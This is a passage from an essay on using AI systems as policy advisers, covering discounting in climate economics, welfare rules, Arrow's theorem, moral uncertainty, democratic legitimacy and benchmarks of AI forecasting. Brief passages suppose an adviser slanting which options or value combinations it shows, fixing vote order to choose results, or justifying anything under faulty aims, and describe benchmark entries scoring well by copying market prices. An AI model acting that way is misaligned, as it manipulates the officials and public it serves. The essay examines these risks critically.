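Growth is a matter of fact, although nobody can know it in advance. If both economists had expected 1.3%, Nordhaus's other two inputs would have given a rate of 4.1% and a present value of $18 billion. Agreeing on growth would therefore shrink the gap between the two present values from about fifty-fold to about fourteen-fold. The rest of the gap comes from δ and η, which are mainly value judgements. Both also depend partly on facts. Stern's 0.1% allows for the chance that humanity dies out before the damage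 occurs, and how much an extra dollar improves a rich person's life is partly a question for psychologists.

The usual argument for setting δ at zero is impartiality. Curing a headache seems to be worth as much in one year as in another, if the pain and the sufferer are the same. Greaves also relays an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, she would be slightly better off in the next, and the timing makes no difference to anyone else. Living later is better for Sarah and worse for nobody, yet a positive δ can make it count as the worse outcome. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, well-being 50 years from now counts for less than half as much as the same well-being today, and well-being 300 years from now counts for about 1% as much.

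On the other side, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that under plausible assumptions a δ of zero would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income for descendants who will probably be richer than they are. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, appeal to agent-relative ethics, the view that people may give extra weight to those close to them. Parents favour their own children over strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour itself over distant descendants. Critics answer that future well-being can be just as valuable even if nobody has a duty to sacrifice so much for it. An AI adviser could explain this debate and catch inconsistencies in a minister's position, but better climate data would not settle the debate.

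Some economists try to avoid the ethical choice by taking the discount rate from the market. They reasonably argue that $10 trillion invested at 3% would grow to more than $190 trillion in a century, and that future people might prefer that to $100 trillion of avoided damage. This argument works only if somebody makes the investment and every generation in between leaves it alone. An article from the Cato Institute adds that interest rates reflect how people trade off present and future within their own lives and leave out the preferences of everyone not yet born. Market data also do not produce a single rate. The Biden administration arrived at 2% and Nordhaus at 4.5% from the same yields on American government bonds, and differences in how economists allow for risk can easily produce such a gap.

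The official US estimate of the damage done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide has changed accordingly, from $42 under President Obama to $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. In 2025, Trump told agencies to stop considering the figure. The Cato Institute article kept the projections of growth and climate damage from GIVE, a model behind the Biden figure, and varied only δ and η across values that economists have defended. The result ranged from $39 to $279.

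Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, surveyed philosophers who had published on discounting and compared their answers with those of economists. The average recommended discount rate was 2.27% in both groups. The philosophers tended to give a lower δ (the rate of pure time preference), but their median η (the elasticity of marginal utility) was higher, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. This is encouraging because it means people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons, but only 15 of the 29 philosophers who replied gave any numbers.

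The survey also shows how much the estimated carbon cost depends on how one combines opinions. Nesje and colleagues ran a climate model with the philosophers' median δ and median η, a pair of values no philosopher held, and got a carbon cost of $219 a ton. When they ran the model separately for each of the ten who had supplied both numbers and took the median path, the cost was $112.

An AI adviser may apply a discount rate even if nobody gives it one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred discount curves from language models' choices and found that OpenAI's GPT-4o discounted hyperbolically, meaning steeply over the near future and less steeply after that. A government relying on such a model could base climate policy on a discount rate that no official had chosen.

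### Adding people up

Choosing between people who live at the same time requires a welfare function. Suppose that a government can either cut payroll tax, or raise benefits and cut the top rate of income tax. The population consists of three equally large groups, and their incomes afterwards, in thousands of dollars, would be:

| | Poorest third | Middle third | Richest third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
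| Payroll tax cut | 10 | 32 | 48 | 90 |
| Higher benefits, lower top rate | 12 | 20 | 56 | 88 |

The payroll tax cut ranks first under a rule that maximises the total. A rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off, which philosophers associate with John Rawls, ranks higher benefits first, because the poorest get 12 instead of 10. An equal-share rule might rank policies by the gap between top and bottom, which would put the payroll tax cut first again, with a gap of 38 against 44. So reducing inequality and helping the poorest can require different policies. The equal-share rule would also rank leaving everybody on 5 above both policies, which few people would accept.

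Many rules lie in between. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes one called Nash welfare, which multiplies people's welfare together instead of adding it. Applied to these incomes, it favours the payroll tax cut, and it ranks policies exactly as Stern's elasticity of 1 does. Nordhaus's elasticity of 2 gives more weight to the poor and narrowly favours higher benefits. The same elasticity makes his climate policy more cautious, because the people who benefit in the climate calculation are the richer ones.

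The *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested how 20 language models allocated resources in a simulated society. Most strongly favoured the highest total, often causing severe inequality, and social persuasion changed their allocations. If a finance ministry had asked one of these models for the best tax policy, the answer would have included an unrequested judgment about distributive justice as well as the economics.

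### When majorities go round in a circle

Instead of choosing a welfare function, a government could let people vote on the policies themselves. Suppose that a parent, a teacher and a doctor rank three options for schools:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Open | Half attendance | Closed |
| Teacher | Half attendance | Closed | Open |
| Doctor | Closed | Open | Half attendance |

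The parent and the doctor prefer open schools to half attendance. The parent and the teacher prefer half attendance to closure. The teacher and the doctor prefer closure to open schools. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no majority choice. If an adviser put the options to a vote two at a time, whichever option it saved for the last round would win, so the adviser could choose the result without changing anyone's opinion.

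Arrow proved in the middle of the last century that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. Given at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of the following conditions, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* summarises:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for any coherent rankings people may have.
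- Social ordering: the result is a ranking, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is weaker than the conclusion people sometimes draw from it, that there is no such thing as the public interest. One way to avoid his result is to relax the first condition. If the options were arranged on a line from open to closed, and each voter liked options less the further those options were from the voter's favourite, the cycle could not arise and the middle voter's favourite would win. The doctor breaks this pattern by liking half attendance least. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no other ordering of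 the options makes all three voters fit the pattern.

Another way around this problem is to use more information than rankings. A ranking does not show whether a parent mildly prefers open schools or will lose a job if they close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in comparing how much different people gain and lose, while Arrow held that such comparisons have "no meaning". Most people make these comparisons daily, such as when they give up a seat on the bus. But gains and losses are hard to measure, and people have a reason to exaggerate theirs if policy depends on their answers.

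A lottery also avoids Arrow's result, which covers only procedures that give a definite answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes lotteries for training AI systems. In the school example, each option would get a one-in-three chance, which is fair but would be difficult for a minister to defend in public.

Developers face the same problem when they train a model on human ratings. They usually fit one scoring function to the pooled judgements of many raters, which reduces disagreements about values to a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys conditions under which such methods provably violate reasonable requirements for combining people's views. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers training methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Somebody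 still has to choose the limits, but these methods make that choice visible.

### Who counts

All these rules require specifying whose interests count, and the word "humanity" does not make that clear. The first Trump administration's estimate of the social cost of carbon was so low partly because it left out damage outside the United States. A government elected by Americans can give reasons for excluding that damage, but the resulting figure does not represent humanity's interest. Greaves notes that the people who would pay for cutting emissions mostly live in rich countries today, while those who would benefit are mainly poorer or not yet born. An adviser that faithfully served each government separately might recommend less action to each than it would if it advised them all together.

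Another difficulty is that policies affect how many people will live in the future. One policy might lead to ten billion people with a welfare of 60 each, and another to twelve billion with 55 each. The second outcome has a higher total welfare but a lower average. Economists who work on discounting usually avoid the issue by assuming that population does not depend on policy, and they leave out other species.

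Some people's claims seem too strong to trade for a larger total benefit. Suppose a dam would save ten million households $100 each but destroy the homes of 5,000 families, who would lose $150,000 each. The gain is $1 billion and the loss is $750 million, so the dam passes a test based on totals even if the families get no compensation. Compensation would cover their financial losses, but it could not replace any ancestors' graves in the valley. Many ethical views forbid some ways of producing the best overall result, such as breaking promises or violating rights. An adviser built purely to maximise a welfare function would not include such limits unless somebody added them.

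### Asking what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way for a very powerful AI system to avoid simply adopting its programmers' values. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed. An AI adviser could apply the same idea to policy. It would set aside what voters want because of false beliefs, and nobody would have to list the correct values beforehand.

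Part of this is hard to object to, since it is what Hume thought reason could do. But it also assumes that better-informed people would agree. The philosophers in the discounting survey knew the arguments about as well as anyone. Of the ten who gave both numbers, six gave answers that implied keeping warming below 2°C by 2100, and four did not. Perhaps they would agree after much more reflection, but nobody can check, so a minister would have to take the adviser's word for it. An adviser with faulty aims could then justify almost anything as what people would want after enough thought. The procedure also requires value judgements, since a devout person and an atheist, for example, may disagree about whether losing one's faith would count as becoming better informed.

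Yudkowsky anticipated some of this by making it easier for people's wishes to block an action than to authorise one. That is sensible for a machine that might reshape the world. But a government must have some policy on schools, even if it only keeps the current one, and an adviser that made no recommendation wherever informed people might disagree could offer little advice on most of the questions governments argue over.

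In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord accept that people disagree about ethics and propose treating moral doubts much like doubts about facts. Where moral theories measure value on a common scale, a person should estimate how likely each theory is to be right, work out how good each option would be if that theory were right, and choose the option with the highest expected value. A minister who follows this method avoids relying on a single theory and gives some weight to claims that matter enormously on a view the minister finds unlikely.

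It is harder to apply than it looks, because the answer depends on the unit used to compare the moral views. Take the $1 trillion of climate damage again, with growth of 1.3%, and suppose that Stern's values and Nordhaus's are equally likely to be right. If a dollar today matters equally on both views, it is worth spending up to the average of $249 billion and $18 billion, which is about $133 billion. But one could just as well suppose that a dollar in 100 years matters equally on both. A dollar today is then worth about 4 future dollars on Stern's view and 56 on Nordhaus's, or 30 on average, so it is worth spending at most about $34 billion. Both calculations use the same two moral views and the same probabilities.

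For moral theories without a common scale, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest adjusting each so that its judgements vary by the same amount across the options. For theories that only rank options, they use a form of voting. These are respectable proposals, though voting brings back some of the difficulties that Arrow identified. It also matters whose uncertainty it is. A minister who is 50% sure of a view is in a different position from a country where half the people are certain of it and half are certain of the opposite. In such a country, splitting the difference may satisfy neither half.

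### Shared principles and conditional advice

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the correct moral theory. These principles might come from beliefs that different cultures already share (such as a commitment to human rights), from what people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or from democratic procedures for combining views.

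Shared beliefs would rule out many terrible policies. But they would not settle the discount rate or the school case, where the human rights to education and health conflict. Theorists also disagree about what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls thought they would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare, and these rules would rank the two tax policies differently. Democratic procedures have to give up one of Arrow's conditions, but people can at least take part in them. Experimenters have begun to test whether AI systems can help groups find statements or rules that most members accept.

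A more modest solution is for the adviser to give conditional advice, recommending one policy to people who value something to a given degree and another to people who value it less. In the GIVE calculations, measures that cut emissions for less than $39 a ton are worthwhile under every combination of ethical values that the analysts tried, and measures that cost more than $279 a ton are worthwhile under none. The choice of values matters only for measures in between. For many policies, the adviser would probably find that people with opposed values should support the same decision.

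Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use a similar approach for a future with AI systems far more capable than people. They ask how the arrival of such systems should change the emphasis each reader already places on economic equality, rather than telling governments how much to care about it. They admit that this helps only if the changes follow a pattern across different outlooks. Otherwise, every ideology would need its own answer.

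Conditional advice also becomes unwieldy as the value judgements multiply. A table can cover two of them, but ten, with five possible settings each, make almost ten million combinations. The adviser has to choose which combinations to show, and it can slant that choice. A busy minister may well take whatever appears in the middle column. One safeguard is to let the opposition, or a teachers' union, ask the same system for the combinations they want to see.

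### Who has the right to decide

Even an adviser that overcame all of this and reliably gave the best recommendation might have no right to impose it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund replies to experts who claim the right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat and still have no right to enforce that diet. Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what governments should do. But he argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

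A public record of accurate forecasts might weaken that objection as it applies to the factual part of an AI system's advice. It would do little for the part that weighs schooling against infections, because no later event shows who weighed them correctly. Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. He defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, so an elected government that ignored good advice would weaken this defense.

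The philosopher Jason Brennan puts far more weight on the quality of decision-making. The competence principle in his book *Against Democracy* (2016) holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. Brennan argues that voters are like a jury, whose verdict should not bind a defendant if the jurors ignored the evidence, because voters also impose their decisions on people who have no choice. On this principle, pupils who lost months of lessons had a complaint if ministers closed schools hastily and without assessing the harm, even if closing them was the right decision.

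Brennan's principle and Estlund's are more compatible than they appear, because showing that a government is incompetent may disqualify its decision without giving anyone else the authority to make it. Applied to AI, the competence principle supports a duty to consult a system that demonstrably improves decisions, which is much weaker than a duty to obey it. The principle also requires a test of competence, and for value judgements any such test would be as controversial as the judgements themselves.

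The philosopher John Danaher worries about a less deliberate transfer of power. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that legitimate decisions require procedures that people can understand and take part in, and that reliance on algorithms may undermine this legitimacy even if the results are good. He doubts that either refusing to use the systems or keeping people involved will fully solve the problem. Refusing would mean giving up better decisions. Having people review the output, or making the systems easier to explain, may not help much if the reasoning is too complex for people to follow.

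The worry applies even to advisers with no formal power. Shulman hopes officials will expect the public to blame them if they depart from an AI system's advice and things go badly. Officials who expect this may stop departing from the advice, and the values in it would then become the government's values without anybody having voted for them.

Governments can reduce the risk by publishing the weights they want an adviser to use. The British Treasury did this for discounting in its 2003 guidance on appraising public projects, which set δ at 1.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, giving a discount rate of 3.5%. Anyone can dispute the 1.5% without understanding a climate model, and a new government can change it. But the formula contains only two value judgements, δ and η. A decision about closing schools involves many more, and governments have not published numbers for most of them.

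## Tests of how well AI forecasts events

Researchers can test how much the written record reveals about the future by training a language model only on old writing and then showing it what happened next. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such a model, talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings.

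They then used talkie to measure how improbable the wording was in each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. The scores are in bits per byte, and each extra bit halves the probability. If two descriptions are both 100 letters long and one scores 0.1 bits per byte higher, it has 10 extra bits in total and is about a thousandth as probable. Scores rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

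*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. In models trained on old texts, surprise began to rise around each model's own cutoff. It stayed flat in a modern model, so the rise is not simply due to later events being harder to put into words. But surprise depends on vocabulary as well as foresight. A sentence about a television broadcast from the moon would be improbable to a model with a 1930 cutoff even if the model assigned a high probability to people getting there.

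Talkie's conversation about whether a second world war was coming is closer to a forecast. Its answer was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*. The answer also mentioned "smouldering animosities" and listed China and Japan, and Italy and Yugoslavia, as possible flashpoints. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and Italy joined the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941, so talkie was more accurate about where fighting might start than about whether a world war would follow. Until 1932, the British government also planned its military spending on the assumption that no great war would come for ten years.

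This is limited evidence about the written record because talkie is a weak model. It predicted that steamships in 2026 would take ten days between London and New York, although the fastest liners of 1930 already took about five. Luo and colleagues asked it about events from before its cutoff, and it correctly dated and explained only 34.5% of them. Bad transcription is part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

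Later text also leaked into the training data, for example through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The leak seems small, since Luo and colleagues found that talkie could give any correct information about only 0.9% of later events. Still, it is hard to interpret a model's answer that no second world war is coming when its training data included a little text about that war.

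### The human record

Talkie's failure would count against AI advisers only if human advisers forecast well. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which raised the question of what made them experts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that these experts' forecasts were on average little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

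Tetlock and colleagues later held forecasting tournaments for volunteers and found that a small share, called superforecasters, were consistently much more accurate than the rest. Superforecasters are now the usual standard for judging AI forecasts. A system that matched them would probably forecast better than most of the people ministers consult.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. A new round starts every two weeks, with 500 questions about events that have not happened yet. The research group Epoch AI points out that no model can therefore have read the answers.

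Half of the questions are dataset questions, which software generates from templates using regularly updated figures such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar implies a probability of about 36%. Examples of market questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* include whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or injure at least 100 uniformed personnel within four months.

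ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last until June. If it lasts, the gap is 0.2 and the score is 0.04. If it breaks down, the gap is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

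Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average. One who exaggerates to 90% will average a worse 0.25, the same as someone who always says 50%.

Since March 2026, the institute has published results as a Brier Index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The institute subtracts the square root of the Brier score from one and multiplies the result by 100. The ceasefire forecast would score 80 if it came true and 20 if it did not.

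People and AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data and code, reports the scores of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, their median forecast scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, so the median forecast beat the market by about 0.017.

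### Likely parity with superforecasters

In July 2026, several AI systems likely matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from a company named Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces a final probability.

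The institute tested whether the remaining difference could be due to chance. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test with too few questions can give a high p-value even when one forecaster is slightly better, so these results don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute's wording, "likely reached parity", seems about right.

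The evidence that AI can match superforecasters is stronger for dataset questions than for market questions. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them in the preliminary results. These questions suit AI systems because they can look up long runs of figures and work out how often something has happened before. Market questions more often concern novel events. Cassi's system was the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters' median on those questions.

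Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objections are specific enough to check.

The first complaint is that the human forecasts date from 2024, while developers keep improving the AI systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although experiments have shown that teams do better. This complaint is fair if the comparison is meant to show what people can achieve at their best. The median of 39 forecasts captures some of the benefit of a team, because individual errors partly cancel, but it misses whatever people learn by arguing with each other.

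The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Good forecasters now use AI for research, so the round may end up comparing AI systems with people who use them.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected some system to pass the human score eventually by chance, because so many of them try. That is a reasonable worry about market questions, where only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry had passed the superforecasters, but chance is a poor explanation for the 17 entries that had passed them on dataset questions.

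### Copying the market

A more serious objection is that ForecastBench's prompt for each market question includes the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system could therefore look like an excellent forecaster by repeating what traders already believed. Good Judgment cites the institute's own finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 would be perfect correlation.

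Dominus tested this on 527 entries with enough resolved market questions. Of these, 442 scored clearly worse than the market, and none scored clearly better once the analysis allowed for the number of entries. Dominus says the 442 did worse than the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and a little more accurate. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

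Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. When each was tested separately, the system beat it by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017, margins that luck would not easily explain. The human forecasters had also seen the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Both were therefore making small corrections to a forecast that traders had already made, so the objection does not show that the people were better.

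How much the market price helps AI forecasts matters for governments, because there is no betting market on most of the questions a ministry asks, such as how many teachers will resign if class sizes go up. The institute runs its own basic models on the same market questions with and without the price. Dominus found that they typically scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. These models lack the tools that the leading systems use, so the gap for a system like Cassi's is unknown and probably smaller.

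Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanations for two of its forecasts cited market prices as a main input. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 meeting, giving a 100% chance of the cut that followed, while the market put it in the low 90s. This single example is weak evidence. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), a 92% forecast would have scored 0.0064, compared with the superforecasters' 0, and the superforecasters would have scored 1 if the cut had not come.

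Trading profits would be better evidence of independent skill, because a forecaster can't make money by simply agreeing with the market price. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports a founder's claim that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them.

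### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests that avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as the bots, automated forecasting systems built by companies and hobbyists. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so that luck on the 99 questions they shared with the professionals could not affect the selection. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

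For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The right-hand column below illustrates each average with an example.

| Contest | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 80% |
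|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

Good Judgment's reply in July pointed out that the professionals had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin". That was out of date by September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the difference between professionals and bots in the latest contest was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935).

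Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, though, and nine did in the spring. Results also depend heavily on which bots are chosen. When Wilson combined all 274 entrants into one team, its score fell to −12.08, so a government that bought an arbitrary system, or averaged many of them, could do much worse than the headline result.

In the spring, the professionals gave better forecasts on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. With only 99 questions, the average could have come out a few points higher or lower, so the spring results are consistent with anything from 76% to 82% on the table's scale.

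Metaculus's contests also partly address the objection that AI systems copy market prices, because the standard prompt for its own bots contains the question, background and recent news but no market price. But the bots can search the web and may find a price there. Given these results and those from ForecastBench, the best AI systems probably now match very good human forecasters on questions of this kind. The blogger Alexander (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that these systems equal or beat the best human forecasters.

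AI forecasts would matter to governments even if they were only as accurate as human ones, because they cost less and take less time. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, thinks a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A ministry that could afford ten human forecasts a year could have thousands from an AI system, and update them daily.

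The Czech National Bank's machine-learning model forecast quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

### From forecasts to policy questions

Contest organisers need questions that resolve soon and have answers anyone can look up. Questions in the spring contest included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver by the end of March and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by the middle of that month. A minister thinking of closing schools, by contrast, would want to know what the pupils will earn in twenty years. No current system has a track record on such long-range questions, and the only way to build one without waiting is to train models only on old texts and test their forecasts against what happened later. Levine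 and colleagues estimate that there is enough historical text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than today's systems.

Accuracy on routine questions may also not carry over to unprecedented events. Alexander notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters relied too much on how slowly things used to change, a mistake that a ministry facing a new virus could also make.

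A correct probability may not help with a decision. If an adviser reports a 70% chance that hospitals will run out of beds, the minister needs to know why the risk is that high and what would lower it. De Neufville considers this the main weakness of human forecasting so far, and hopes AI systems will be able to answer the follow-up questions that human teams are too slow and expensive to handle.

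Those follow-up questions are mostly conditional, such as how full the hospitals will be if schools close. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters in late 2026. These researchers were working on a new test. Until the results are in, nobody should assume that a good score on ForecastBench carries over to the questions governments ask.

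Even an accurate conditional forecast can be confounded. For example, governments tend to close schools when an epidemic is already bad, so a forecast can associate closures with fuller hospitals even if closures don't cause them. One proposed remedy is to have the AI system forecast every combination of the relevant conditions, then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human team but take an AI system little computing time. Somebody still has to choose the right conditions, and Alexander knows of no study of how well the method works.

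The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to test causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure the decision's true effect, then score forecasts against it. This should show whether a system can tell a cause from a coincidence, at least in a world with fixed rules, but it is harder to simulate citizens who read the government's forecasts and change their plans.

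## Tests of how well AI predicts what a policy will do

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested language models' causal forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute, using a simulated epidemic instead of the game Freeciv. They ran outbreaks in four regions of 5,000 simulated people for 20 days and described them to the models. A vaccine that made each exposure 95% less likely to infect a person would then be given to 25%, 50% or 90% of the people on day 21. The models forecast the number of new infections by day 40 or 60, and the researchers replayed each case 1,000 times to see what tended to happen.

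All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. But when there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the textbook equations for an epidemic. The researchers used the least reasoning each model allowed, so the test probably understates what the models can do.

No such equations exist for most policies, so most tests compare an AI model's predictions with the results of randomised trials.

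### Ranking effects and getting their size right

In a 2026 paper in Nature, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how well GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with about 119,000 participants in the United States. The original researchers had preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance, and had measured 469 effects. Ashokkumar's team told GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would after reading different messages, and used the differences between the average answers as its predicted effects. These correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies that were not public at the model's cutoff, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. But they were around twice as big as the real effects, as the economist Steve Bickley stresses in a commentary.

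A high correlation means only that larger predictions go with larger results. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is twice the actual effect.

Overestimating a policy's effect can make it seem worth its cost when it isn't. Suppose a health ministry can send one of several letters to a million people for $2 million, and values each extra vaccination at $100. A model predicts that the best letter will raise vaccination by 3 percentage points, or 30,000 extra vaccinations worth $3 million. If the true effect is 1.5 points, the benefit is $1.5 million and the ministry loses $500,000, so it should not send any letter, even though the model correctly identified the best one.

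Models do not always exaggerate by the same factor, so the ministry cannot correct them by halving every prediction. Spotify's engineering article *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to predict how often people would click on different news headlines. The predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect, and halving them would have left about a fifth. To know whether to raise or lower a model's predictions, a ministry needs results from trials similar to the one it has in mind.

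Human experts are not clearly better at predicting experimental results. Ashokkumar's team also examined 15 megastudies, which test many treatments against the same outcome. GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with these results, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. Combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had already compared GPT-4 with 119 experts on one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, and the experts' had 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5, the previous model, was 0.07.

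### Getting the direction right

An AI adviser that cannot predict the size of an effect may still predict whether a policy helps or harms. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) took 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each, an OpenAI model chose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a statement that there was no relationship. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, though its training data may have included some of the papers. When asked each question several times, the model was nearly always right on 71% of the conclusions and nearly always wrong on 18%. The conclusions it got wrong were often about ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. An official who repeatedly gets the same answer therefore learns little about whether it is correct.

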